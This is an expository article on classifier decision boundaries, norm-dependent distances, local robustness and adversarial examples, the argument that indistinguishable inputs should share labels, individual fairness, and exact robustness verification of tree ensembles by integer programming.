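# Decision boundaries of learned models, and why near-identical inputs with different labels are a safety concern

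## What a decision boundary is

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. Examples include spam filters, programs that read handwritten digits, and programs that sort loan applications into "approve" and "refuse". A learning algorithm usually fits the sorting rule to labeled examples. The finished rule gives a label to every possible input, most of which nobody has ever looked at. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the label changes from one class to another.

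Near a decision boundary, almost identical inputs can get different labels. This is often harmless, since any cutoff for approving loans will separate some similar applications. It becomes a safety concern when the boundary separates two inputs that a person would see as the same thing. In an example from the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a neural network correctly labels a picture of a panda, but labels it a wombat after someone adds an almost imperceptible amount of noise. The textbook treats such a change as both a sign of an unreliable learning algorithm and a weakness that attackers can exploit.

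### Scores, regions and ties

Most classifiers work through scores. The input x is a list of n numbers, called features: the brightness of each pixel, say, or a borrower's age and income. From these the model computes one score for each of K classes, f₁(x) to f_K(x), and outputs the class with the highest score:

$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_k f_k(x)$$

With two classes, a single score and a threshold are enough to classify an input. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) set the threshold at zero in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a study of malware detection from 2013. They classify a file with a negative score as legitimate and any other file as malicious.

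The decision region of a class is the set of all inputs to which the model gives that class's label. Two regions meet where their classes tie for the highest score, which is how *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion and colleagues, 2020) defines the boundary. A tie below the highest score does not separate regions. If three classes score 1, 1 and 5 at some input, the third class wins there and at all nearby inputs, so the label does not change. *Dynamics to decision* (2026) therefore does not count such a tie as an active boundary.

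Defining the boundary by ties works when scores vary smoothly, but some scores jump. A decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, might score "refuse" at 0.9 for every income up to 30,000 and at 0.2 for every income above it. "Approve" and "refuse" never tie, yet the label flips at 30,000. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) covers this case by defining an input as on the boundary between classes i and j if an arbitrarily small change can switch the label from one to the other. Because this definition uses only labels and distances, it applies to any classifier, including tree ensembles, whose scores jump, and neural networks, whose scores are continuous.

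If only the labels matter, a classifier's decision boundaries are practically the whole model, and *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) starts from the observation that they describe a classifying network entirely. The model learns these boundaries, and they need not fall where the classes themselves divide. *Dynamics to decision* distinguishes the learned boundary from the Bayes boundary, which for two classes is the set of inputs where both labels are in fact equally probable.

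### The distance to the boundary of a linear classifier

How far an input lies from the nearest label change has an exact answer for one simple family of models. A linear classifier with two classes multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant b:

$$f(x) = w \cdot x + b = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b$$

The sign of f(x) determines the label, so the boundary is the set of points where f(x) = 0. This set is a straight line for two features, a plane for three, and a hyperplane, the flat equivalent, for more.

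Measuring distance also requires a rule for the size of a change, called a norm. If δ is the list of changes to the features, its L2 norm is its ordinary Euclidean length, its L∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any one feature, and its L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. All three belong to the family of Lp norms.

The derivation takes two steps. A change δ shifts the score by w·δ, so to reach the boundary from x it has to cancel the score exactly: w·δ = −f(x). Hölder's inequality, a standard result, then limits how far a change of a given size can shift the score:

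$$|w \cdot \delta| \le \|w\|_q \, \|\delta\|_p, \qquad \text{where } \tfrac{1}{p} + \tfrac{1}{q} = 1$$

The quantity ‖w‖_q is the dual norm of the weights. No change smaller than |f(x)| / ‖w‖_q can therefore reach the boundary, and a well-chosen change of exactly that size does reach it. The distance is

$$d_p(x) = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\|w\|_q}$$

Mangasarian (1997), in *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane*, used an explicit formula of this kind to project a point onto a plane in any norm, and Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise*, proved the distance formula for each Lp norm. L2 is its own dual, while L1 and L∞ are duals of each other. L∞ measures only the largest change to any one feature, so the shortest route to the boundary moves all the features at once, and the distance depends on the sum of the sizes of the weights.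 L1 adds up the changes to all the features, so the shortest route changes only the feature with the largest weight.

The classifier f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10 gives the input (3, 1) a score of 9 + 4 − 10 = 3. The input's distances to the decision boundary are as follows.

| Norm of the change | Dual norm of w = (3, 4) | Distance to the boundary | A nearest boundary point |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | √(3² + 4²) = 5 | 3/5 = 0.6 | (2.64, 0.52) |
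| L∞ | 3 + 4 = 7 | 3/7 ≈ 0.43 | (2.57, 0.57) |
| L1 | max(3, 4) = 4 | 3/4 = 0.75 | (3, 0.25) |

An input's distance from the decision boundary depends on the norm, so calling an input "far from the boundary" means little without naming the norm. The nearest point on the boundary can also change with the norm. The distances differ only mildly with two features, but they can differ greatly with many. For a linear model with 10,000 features, each with a weight of 1 or −1, an input with a score of 3 is at a distance of 3 from the boundary in L1, 0.03 in L2 and 0.0003 in L∞.

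The distance is also a worst-case figure, because it measures change in the direction that reaches the boundary soonest. Franceschi and colleagues show that for a linear classifier with n features, random noise measured in L2 has to be larger than this distance by a factor of roughly √n before it has an appreciable chance of altering the label. For 10,000 features, that factor is about 100. A model can therefore pass many tests with random noise even when a very small change in the worst direction would alter the label.

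### Why the score gap is not a distance

The score gap is the difference between a model's highest and second-highest class scores at an input. If a classifier has only one score f, we can treat the other class's score as always 0, so the gap in the example is 3. The score gap takes almost no computation and is easy to mistake for a safety margin.

Many models convert their scores into percentages with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. Scores of 3 and 0 give a confidence of about 95%. Multiplying w and b by 10 changes the classifier to 30x₁ + 40x₂ − 100 and raises the score at (3, 1) to 30, so the confidence falls short of 100% by less than one part in ten trillion. But 30x₁ + 40x₂ − 100 = 0 is the same line as before, and the L2 distance to it is 30/50, which is still 0.6.

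Engineers routinely rescale a finished model's scores to correct its overconfidence. This is called temperature scaling. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) points out that multiplying all the scores by any positive constant leaves every label unchanged, but if one class has the highest score, the model's confidence in that class approaches 100% as the constant grows. Rescaling can therefore change a model's confidence on an input from 60% to 99.99% without moving its decision boundary.

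Dividing the score by the norm of the weights removes the arbitrary scale. Textbooks on linear classifiers distinguish the functional margin, which is a score, from the geometric margin, which is a distance. *Linear Classification of data with Support Vector Machines* (2016) obtains the geometric margin by this division. "Margin" alone can mean either, so readers have to check which is meant.

With three or more classes, the class with the second-highest score may not be the one with the nearest boundary. For linear models, *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) finds the distance to each rival class's boundary by dividing the gap between the winner's score and the rival's by the norm of the difference between their weights. The nearest boundary is the one with the smallest result. Suppose an input scores 5 for "cat", 4 for "dog" and 2 for "fox". If the difference between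 the cat and dog weights has norm 1, and the difference between the cat and fox weights has norm 10, the boundary with dog is 1/1 = 1 away and the boundary with fox is 3/10 = 0.3 away. The smallest change to the input that alters the label therefore changes it to "fox".

The score gap can still help compare inputs within a single model. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) compared score gaps with estimated distances to the boundary on 10,000 test images, for a range of image classifiers trained specifically to resist small changes. In most of these models, ranking the images by gap and by distance gave similar orders, with a correlation of up to 0.86. In two others, the gap was a poor guide to which inputs were fragile. A small gap may therefore be a useful warning in a model already checked for this agreement, but it does not give the distance, and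 the result does not extend to models with ordinary training.

### Neighbourhoods, robustness and counterexamples

In practice people often ask a yes-or-no question instead of measuring the distance: does the label stay the same throughout a neighbourhood of fixed size? The usual neighbourhood is the ε-ball, the set of all inputs within distance ε of x in a stated norm. A model is locally robust at x if every input in the ball gets the label that x gets:

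$$\|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \hat{y}(x') = \hat{y}(x)$$

The distance to the boundary is the upper limit on the ε for which this holds. In the example, with ε = 0.5, the linear classifier is locally robust at (3, 1) in L2 and L1, where the distances are 0.6 and 0.75. It is not locally robust in L∞, where the distance is only 0.43. The input (2.55, 0.55) differs from (3, 1) by 0.45 in each feature, and its score is 7.65 + 2.2 − 10 = −0.15, which puts it on the other side of the line. An input like this, within ε of the original but with a different label, is a counterexample to local robustness.

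The formula compares the model's labels only with each other, not with the correct label, so a model can be locally robust and wrong throughout the ball. (Global robustness is a different and more awkward requirement, that the model be consistent on all pairs of nearby inputs.) The definition of an adversarial example also involves correctness, because it is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make the model mislabel it. If the model labelled the original correctly, an adversarial example within ε of it is also a counterexample to local robustness. A counterexample need not be an adversarial example, since a small change may turn a wrong label into the right one.

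Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For every network they studied and every image they tried, they produced a copy that the network mislabelled but that was hard to tell from the original by eye. These inputs need not sit right at the boundary. Biggio and colleagues observe that a slight shift of the threshold easily thwarts an attacker who only just crosses the boundary, so the attacker does better to continue until the model is confidently wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, include high confidence in the wrong answer in their description of the phenomenon, which is another reason not to treat confidence as protection.

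### Near-identical and indistinguishable

Two inputs are near-identical if they lie within ε of each other in a stated norm, which anyone can check by arithmetic. They are indistinguishable if a person who sees both cannot tell them apart, which depends on the person, the screen and the viewing time. Descriptions of adversarial examples tend to treat these separate properties as one. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), for instance, describes pairs of pictures that seem identical to the human eye and then restates this, "mathematically speaking", as a small norm of the difference.

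Two changes to a picture can rank in opposite order under L∞ and L2. A picture of a handwritten digit in the standard MNIST collection has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1. Brightening every pixel by 0.05 is a change of 0.05 in L∞ and 1.4 in L2. Turning one black pixel white is a change of 1 in both, so it is by far the larger change in L∞ but the smaller one in L2. Franceschi and colleagues also show that noise drawn under different norms looks different.

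The link between numerical distance and perception is even looser outside images. If a loan model records income in euros instead of thousands of euros, the numerical difference between two applicants' incomes grows a thousandfold, though the applicants are the same. Biggio and colleagues say that the right measure depends on the application. For spam, they suggest a limit on the number of words the sender can change without losing the sense of the message. Someone has to choose the norm and ε, and no theorem about the model can show whether that choice matches what people can tell apart, which is an empirical question.

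Even with both fixed, the distance is usually too hard to compute exactly. For a linear classifier, it takes one division. For deep neural networks, Mickisch and colleagues call the exact calculation intractable and rely on approximations. The DeepFool method treats the network as linear around the current input, uses the linear formula to step towards the boundary, and repeats until the label changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that the change it finds is not guaranteed to be the smallest. A successful search still gives an upper bound, because the boundary is at most as far away as the label change it found. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) uses adversarial attacks in this way. An unsuccessful search gives no bound, because it may have missed a nearby label change.

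## Why indistinguishable inputs should receive the same label

A local robustness check compares a model's labels only with each other, so it takes an argument to get from a failed check to a mistake. For inputs that people can judge by looking, such as photographs, the argument is short:

1. A competent person who sees x and x′ cannot tell them apart.
2. The correct label for an input is the one a competent person would give on seeing it.
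3. So x and x′ have the same correct label.
4. A model that gives them different labels is therefore wrong about at least one of them.

It is possible to tell that a model has made an error without knowing the correct label. If a model labels one of two indistinguishable photographs "panda" and the other "wombat", at least one label is wrong, and both are wrong if the photographs show a koala.

### The premise that carries the weight

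Step 4 is a matter of logic, and anyone can test premise 1 by showing the pair of inputs to people. The argument depends mainly on premise 2, which makes human judgement the standard of correctness. Without some such standard, we can't conclude anything about which labels are correct from what people can or cannot see.

Common definitions in the field include this premise. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* compares a model with a "ground-truth classifier", interpreted as how a human would classify the data, including altered pictures that would never appear in an ordinary collection. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, define erroneous behaviour as disagreement with a "human decision oracle". Accepting the premise is practical for pictures because, as *Adversarial Gain* (2018) points out, image datasets record what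 people perceived rather than verified facts, so human perception is already the standard of truth in the training data.

Step 3 also depends on a smaller, unstated assumption that people who cannot tell two inputs apart would give them the same label. This fails when they are guessing. Someone who sees the same blurred animal twice might answer "dog" the first time and "wolf" the second. If both answers are acceptable, a model that labels one of two indistinguishable images "dog" and the other "wolf" has made no mistake. The argument therefore applies only to inputs with a single acceptable label, which excludes borderline cases.

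Wang, Gao and Qi (2016), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples*, put these assumptions into symbols. They write f₁ for the model and f₂ for the oracle, the process that generates the true labels, which they take to be free of noise. The function g₂ picks out the features that matter to the oracle, and d₂ is the distance between two inputs in those features. (People reading a handwritten digit ignore the background pixels, so a change there adds nothing to d₂.) An adversarial example x′ then has to meet three conditions:

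$$f_1(x) \neq f_1(x'), \qquad d_2(g_2(x), g_2(x')) < \delta_2, \qquad f_2(x) = f_2(x')$$

Checking the last condition would require the oracle's labels. Wang and colleagues observe that most earlier studies left it out, and so assumed without stating it that a small change leaves the oracle's answer alone:

$$P\big(f_2(x) = f_2(x') \,\big|\, d_2(g_2(x), g_2(x')) < \delta_2\big) = 1$$

This equation serves as step 3. It is too strong if taken literally for a fixed δ₂, because the oracle itself assigns some close pairs to different categories.

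No tool can compute d₂ for a human being, so verifiers work with near-identical inputs and must also assume that these are indistinguishable. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this in their example of a network that reads a slightly altered red traffic light as green, where they approximate the human oracle by treating any two inputs within a very small Lp distance as the same. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) also state that they assume their small changes do not alter the true class.

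### A specification for inputs nobody has labelled

Verifying a program means proving that it meets a specification, a precise statement of what it should do. For a program that sorts numbers, we can easily specify that the output must contain the same numbers as the input, in ascending order. Nobody can specify "this picture contains a pedestrian" as precisely, which is largely why engineers train networks for such tasks instead of programming them.

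In *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues describe obtaining a specification as a key challenge in verifying networks. Engineers can work out properties by hand for each system or look for properties that are desirable in every network. Katz and colleagues put robustness in the second group. Local robustness can be checked without knowing the correct label, so it applies to inputs no person has examined as well as to training data. A violation counts as an error because indistinguishable inputs should receive the same label.

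This advantage has lasted. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), which presents a tool for specifying and verifying learned models, describes settings where specifying the model's full function is impractical or even impossible, but local robustness is still well defined. It also criticizes research for concentrating on this narrow set of properties.

Katz and colleagues list the need to choose ε for each input as a drawback, since an input deep inside a region should tolerate a larger change than one near a boundary. In their own trial, the number of inputs that passed also depended on how much they allowed the scores to change. They took a network from a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft and required the score for every label to change by less than a set tolerance across all inputs within a distance of 0.018. Of five arbitrary inputs, three passed with a tolerance of 0.01, four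 with 0.02 and all five with 0.03. The researchers did not need to know the right manoeuvre to run the test.

Software testers have long faced a similar difficulty, which they call the oracle problem. A test is useless without some way to tell a right output from a wrong one. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) describes a remedy called metamorphic relations, which are known relations between the outputs for related inputs. A tester may not know the value of sin(1.3), but knows that sin(x) = sin(π − x), so a program that returns clearly different values for the two sides has a bug. The rule that indistinguishable inputs get the same label is also a metamorphic relation.

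A tester learns more from a violation when the correct label of the original input is known. Huang and colleagues build their test oracle for local robustness around a set of correctly labelled inputs, and accept a test case only if it lies close to them. If the model labels the original correctly but gives the altered copy a different label, it has mislabelled the copy. Without a labelled original, the tester knows that the model has mislabelled at least one of the two inputs, but not which.

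The argument is about pairs of inputs in which neither has a special status, so it fits global robustness more closely than local robustness. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) notes that most verification work still uses local robustness, and classifies global robustness as a relational property, meaning one that compares several runs of the network.

### Counting errors without labels

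The argument also gives a number. Suppose a tester has 1,000 pairs of indistinguishable photographs, with no photograph in more than one pair, and the model gives different labels within 80 of the pairs. Each of those 80 pairs contains at least one error. No error can count towards two pairs, because the pairs share no photographs. So the model has mislabelled at least 80 of the 2,000 photographs, an error rate of at least 4%, and the tester has not consulted a single label. In general, if the model splits m out of n disjoint pairs,

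$$\text{error rate on the } 2n \text{ inputs} \;\ge\; \frac{m}{2n}$$

No two pairs may share an image. If the tester had compared one photograph with 80 altered copies and found 80 disagreements, the model might have made only one error, by mislabelling the original and labelling every copy correctly.

The 4% also applies only to those 2,000 photographs. If each pair consists of an ordinary photograph and an altered copy, all 80 errors may be on the copies, and the model's error rate on ordinary photographs could be zero. A tester who found the pairs by searching for disagreements cannot use the 4% to estimate how often the model fails in daily use.

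The split pairs give only a lower bound on the error rate. With two classes, each split pair contains exactly one error, while each of the other 920 pairs, whose labels match, contains none or two. The true error rate could therefore be anything from 4% to 96%, and more pairs would not close this gap. *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) proves a related limit for yes-or-no labels: estimating a model's inaccuracy requires at least as many labelled inputs as the VC dimension of the class of possible true labelling rules, however many unlabelled inputs the evaluator uses. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that rules in the class can label in every possible way. Consistency checks do not avoid this limit, because they give a lower bound on the error rate, not an estimate of it.

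### Consistent and wrong

On inputs with one acceptable label, a perfectly accurate model must be consistent, but even perfect consistency does not guarantee accuracy. A model that answers "cat" to every input has no decision boundary, so it passes every consistency check, at every ε and in every norm. If the inputs come equally from ten classes, it is wrong 90% of the time.

Less extreme models can be consistently wrong too. A network that has learned to recognise huskies by the snow behind them will call a wolf in the snow a husky, and will probably still do so when someone alters a few pixels. Zhang (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, measured how common such errors are when language models answer financial questions under various kinds of perturbation. Across four datasets and two families of models, 60% of incorrect answers had a consistency score of 0.8 or higher. Any method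 that looks only for disagreement will miss errors like these. The figure does not carry over to image classifiers, which have different kinds of inputs and perturbations, but it is a reason not to treat agreement as evidence that an answer is correct.

Consistency is a poor target on its own, because a model rewarded only for giving neighbouring inputs the same label can get full reward by labelling every input "cat". Requiring consistency makes sense alongside a measure of accuracy on labelled data.

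### When the correct label depends on facts people cannot see

Premise 2 is false for many tasks. Elsayed and colleagues give the example of deciding whether a number is prime, where the answer is objective and doesn't depend on a person's quick guess. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) extends this to vision, arguing that human labellers may be the best available approximation to the truth, but their perception cannot define it because people make mistakes and fall for optical illusions. Some tasks have a better oracle than a person. Wang and colleagues mention malicious PDF files, which can be identified by opening them in a virtual machine and observing what happens.

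The argument is hard to apply to medicine because the expert can be wrong, and a later biopsy may prove it. Huang and colleagues describe a network that changes its diagnosis of a tumour after an alteration to the scan that no human can see, and they name the medical expert as the oracle. If malignant tumours left a faint texture in the scan, too weak for any radiologist to notice, two scans could look the same to every expert and still have different correct labels. A model that told them apart would be doing better than the experts, but under the argument in its original form, this would count as an error.

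Small differences between inputs can, at least in principle, carry real evidence about their class. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) constructs an artificial example. One feature usually reveals the class, and each of many others provides weak evidence, averaging r in one class and −r in the other. Together the weak features identify the class almost perfectly, but shifting each by 2r toward the other class's average makes them indistinguishable from that class's weak features. On these data, a classifier that is at least 99% accurate on unaltered inputs is at most 19% accurate under worst-case changes of this size. If people could not see a shift of 2r, a classifier that matched their perception would have to ignore real evidence. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) concludes that this conflict is not intrinsic to image classification, though it does not guarantee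 perfect accuracy and robustness together. Neither result establishes whether a particular kind of medical scan is more like the artificial data or the images in the 2020 paper.

I think the best reply to the objection is to replace premise 2 with a claim about the world, that the difference between x and x′ is irrelevant to the fact that determines the label.

Measurement error is one reason to expect two inputs to share a label. If a hospital scans a patient twice within a minute, noise in the scanner makes the two images slightly different, but the tumour is the same. A model that labels one scan "malignant" and the other "benign" is wrong about one of them, whatever a biopsy later finds, and even if no radiologist could have made the diagnosis. A verifier can therefore set ε to the scanner's error, provided that every input within ε of a scan is an image the same patient could have produced.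 The evidence for that has to come from repeated scans rather than from tests of what radiologists can see.

Two readings within measurement error of each other are certain to have the same correct label only if they measure the same thing. Suppose a clinic diagnoses diabetes at a fasting glucose of 7.0 mmol/L, with an instrument accurate to within 0.2. Readings of 6.9 and 7.1 may come from the same blood, in which case one true value determines the label for both. They may also come from two patients, one truly below the threshold and one truly above it, and then the labels should differ. If a law attaches its consequence to the recorded number itself, even two readings of the same blood should receive different labels when they fall on opposite sides of the threshold, however close they are.

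The other reason to give two inputs the same label is that the difference between them is irrelevant to the task, even though they may look quite different. Huang and colleagues cite a driving controller that steers left instead of right when someone adds rain to the camera image. From the driver's point of view, the rain should not change which way the car turns.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) takes this furthest by dropping human judgement as the standard of truth. Its general rule is that if a relation P holds between inputs, a relation Q must hold between their unknown true answers. A model whose outputs break Q is wrong about at least one input. In the simplest case, P is that the inputs are equivalent and Q is that their labels are identical. In another case, a forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World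 Cup must also give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage, and anyone can check this without knowing who will win.

They tested the method on Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any human and rates positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). In a position without pawns or castling rights, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the game. Across 200,000 such positions, the engine's ratings for the same position differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.25 in 0.6%. When two ratings of one position differ by 0.25, at least one of them is off by 0.125 or more. An amateur who knows the rules can therefore see that the engine has made a mistake, even though no grandmaster could supply the true rating. The rules of chess guarantee that the two boards should get the same rating, but a hospital or a bank would need evidence that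 its own paired inputs should get the same label.

### Individual fairness, and who decides what is similar

Tables of personal data raise the problem in another form. Nobody perceives a row of figures about a loan applicant in the way they perceive a photograph, so "indistinguishable" has no obvious meaning. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed a parallel rule, now known as individual fairness: people who are similar with respect to the task should receive similar treatment. A metric d(x, y) between 0 and 1 states how different two people are for the purpose at hand. The classifier M assigns each person a probability for every outcome, and it must satisfy

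$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x, y)$$

where D is the statistical distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two people's probabilities. If the only outcomes are "approve" and "refuse", D is simply the difference in the chance of approval. Two applicants at a distance of 0.05 may have chances of 70% and 74%, but not 70% and 80%.

Dwork and colleagues use probabilities deliberately. If a classifier with a hard boundary is certain to approve one person and certain to refuse another, the statistical distance between their outcomes is 1, which the rule allows only for people at the maximum distance from each other. Randomising lets the chance of approval fall gradually instead of dropping abruptly at a boundary. Dwork and colleagues note that giving everyone the same probabilities, the counterpart of the cat model, always satisfies the rule, so they look for the classifier with the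 smallest loss among those that satisfy it.

A violation also means something slightly different. If the metric is right, treating two similar loan applicants differently is itself the fault. The model need not be wrong about either applicant, because there may be no correct answer to whether a particular person should get a loan.

Much then depends on the metric. Dwork and colleagues expect a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it, rather than trusting the company that makes the decisions to choose it. They want the metric to be public and open to revision, and they call justifying its availability one of the most challenging parts of their framework. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) raises the question of what "similar" means and mentions that a human arbiter could decide instead. The choice can be openly political.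 Dwork and colleagues discuss adjusting the distances between groups, on the view that existing measures miss potential left undeveloped by unequal access to resources.

Using an Lp norm on the columns of the table does not settle which inputs should count as similar. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) notes that in many realistic settings the right metric will not be a simple function of the features the model receives. Two applicants who differ only in their postcode may be far apart in the table but equally creditworthy. Applicants who match in every column may also differ in something that nobody recorded.

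## How tree ensembles change labels, and how the nearest change is found

A decision tree sorts inputs by a series of tests, each comparing one feature with a fixed threshold. An input starts at the top, goes left or right at each test, and ends at a leaf, which holds a label or a number. Each test limits one feature from above or below, so the inputs that reach a given leaf fill a box with sides parallel to the axes. If a tree tests whether income is at most 30,000 and, for people above that, whether age is at most 25, one of its boxes contains everyone older than 25 who earns more than 30,000. Every possible input falls in exactly one box.

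A single tree is usually too crude to be accurate, so engineers combine many. The trees in a random forest vote or average their outputs. In gradient-boosted trees, each tree outputs a number, and the sum determines the label. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) says these models are popular in finance because they handle tables of data easily.

Each tree is a step function whose output is constant inside each of its boxes and jumps at the edges. The ensemble sums the trees' outputs, so its score is also a step function. The thresholds of all the trees together cut the input space into smaller boxes, called cells, and the score is constant within each cell. The decision boundary runs along the cell edges where the score jumps enough to change the label.

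### A label that flips and flips back

Here are three trees, each with one test, for inputs with two features.

| Tree | Test | Output if true | Output if false |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | x₁ ≤ 0.50 | −1 | +1 |
| T2 | x₁ ≤ 0.52 | +1 | −1 |
| T3 | x₂ ≤ 0.3 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

The label is "approve" if the total is above zero and "refuse" otherwise. The three thresholds make six cells, with these totals:

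| | x₁ ≤ 0.50 | 0.50 < x₁ ≤ 0.52 | x₁ > 0.52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ > 0.3 | +0.5 | +2.5 | +0.5 |
| x₂ ≤ 0.3 | −0.5 | +1.5 | −0.5 |

With x₂ fixed at 0.10, the total goes from −0.5 to +1.5 and back to −0.5 as x₁ rises, so the label changes from "refuse" to "approve" and back within a range of 0.02. Each tree looks normal on its own. T1 raises the score for high values of x₁, T2 lowers it, and the two cancel everywhere except in the narrow strip between their thresholds.

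The input (0.40, 0.10) gets "refuse". Raising x₁ past 0.50 takes a change of 0.10, and raising x₂ past 0.3 takes a change of 0.20, so the distance to the boundary is 0.10 in L∞. (It is also 0.10 in L1 and L2, because the shortest route changes only one feature.)

The score does not indicate how far an input is from the boundary. At (0.499, 0.10) the total is still −0.5, although the boundary is only 0.001 away. At (0.51, 0.10) the total is +1.5, three times as far from zero, but moving the input by 0.01 is enough to change the label.

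The score is constant inside a cell, so its gradient is zero there, and at the edge the gradient does not exist. The distance formula for linear classifiers therefore does not apply, and methods like DeepFool have no usable gradient. An attacker can still try altered inputs and check their labels. Any altered input that gets a different label gives an upper bound on the distance to the nearest change.

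### Checking a single tree

For one tree, the exact distance is easy to compute. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, give a method that works leaf by leaf. Each leaf i has a box, which allows feature t to range over an interval from lₜ to rₜ. If the input's value for that feature already lies in the interval, the feature needs no change. Otherwise it has to move to the nearer end. In L∞ the cost of reaching the leaf is the largest of these moves, and the distance to the boundary is the lowest cost among the leaves with a different label:

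$$r^* = \min_{i:\, v_i \ne y_0} \; \max_t \; \mathrm{dist}\big(x_t, (l_t^i, r_t^i]\big)$$

Here y₀ is the input's label and vᵢ is the label at leaf i.

The six cells in the example could be the leaves of one larger tree. From (0.40, 0.10), the "approve" cell directly to the right is 0.10 away. The three cells in the upper row are each 0.20 away, because x₂ has to rise by 0.20 and x₁ never has to move further than that. The minimum distance is 0.10, as before.

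The method visits every leaf once. Chen and colleagues make the running time proportional to the number of nodes in the tree by updating the distance from the input on the way down instead of storing a full box at every node.

An input with x₁ = 0.50 exactly still satisfies T1's test and gets "refuse", so x₁ has to be slightly more than 0.50 to change the label. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, point out that Chen and colleagues' formula stops on the edge itself, which may belong to the neighbouring box. They correct this by moving to the next number the computer can represent, a tiny change that an exact verifier needs.

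### Why an ensemble is harder

Merging an ensemble into one tree works for three trees with one test each, but the number of cells grows very quickly. An ensemble with 20 features and ten thresholds on each has 11²⁰ cells, or about 7 × 10²⁰. The count alone does not prove that finding the nearest change is hard, since a clever method might skip most of the cells. However, *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) showed that no method is likely to be fast on every ensemble.

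Finding an input with a positive score for a tree ensemble is NP-complete, which means that a proposed solution is quick to check but no known method finds one quickly in every case. The proof translates a standard NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into trees. A 3-SAT problem is a list of m clauses such as "A or not B or C", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true.

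Each of the m clauses becomes a small tree that tests the clause's three variables in turn and outputs +1 if the clause is true and −m if it is false. The total is m if every clause is true and at most (m − 1) − m = −1 if any clause is false. The ensemble therefore gives some input a positive score exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution, so a fast method for finding the nearest change in every ensemble would also solve 3-SAT quickly. The proof holds for any norm, because finding any input with the other label, however far away, is already hard.

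Calzavara and colleagues report that the hardness largely carries over even to ensembles of stumps, which are trees with a single test. The L∞ norm is an exception because each feature can move by up to ε regardless of the others, and each stump uses only one feature. A verifier can therefore find the worst value of each feature separately and add up the results. In L1, the features share one budget, so the verifier also has to find the best way to divide it.

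These are worst-case results. Kantchelian and colleagues acknowledge that ensembles produced by ordinary training may be easy to attack in practice, and they built a method that finds the nearest label change exactly.

Real ensembles are awkward to analyze because different trees test the same features. Suppose the input is (0.51, 0.40), which gets "approve" with a total of +2.5, and each feature may change by up to 0.02. T1 drops to −1 if x₁ falls to 0.50, T2 drops to −1 if x₁ rises above 0.52, and T3 stays at +0.5. Adding each tree's worst case gives −1.5, so by this calculation the label could change. But x₁ cannot be both at 0.50 and above 0.52, and the lowest total that any allowed input reaches is +0.5. The label doesn't change until x₂ falls to 0.3, so the true distance to the nearest change is 0.10, while the tree-by-tree calculation guarantees only 0.01.

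### Exact distances by integer programming

Kantchelian and colleagues turn the search into a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Well-developed commercial software exists for solving such problems.

Each distinct test in the ensemble gets a variable that is 1 if the test is true and 0 if it is false. In the example, p₁ stands for x₁ ≤ 0.50, p₂ for x₁ ≤ 0.52 and p₃ for x₂ ≤ 0.3. Further variables record which leaf is active in each tree. Constraints make exactly one leaf active per tree, and it has to be the leaf that the tests lead to. For trees with one test each, the leaf variables drop out and the total is

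$$0.5 - 2p_1 + 2p_2 - p_3, \qquad \text{with } p_1 \le p_2$$

The condition p₁ ≤ p₂ means that any number that is at most 0.50 is also at most 0.52. It rules out the impossible combination p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0, which caused the false alarm at (0.51, 0.40).

At (0.40, 0.10) all three variables are 1 and the total is −0.5. The solver then looks for the allowed combination that makes the total positive with the smallest change to the input. Setting p₁ to 0 requires a change of 0.10 and gives a total of +1.5. Setting p₃ to 0 requires a change of 0.20 and gives a total of +0.5. The solver returns 0.10 and proves that no smaller change makes the total positive.

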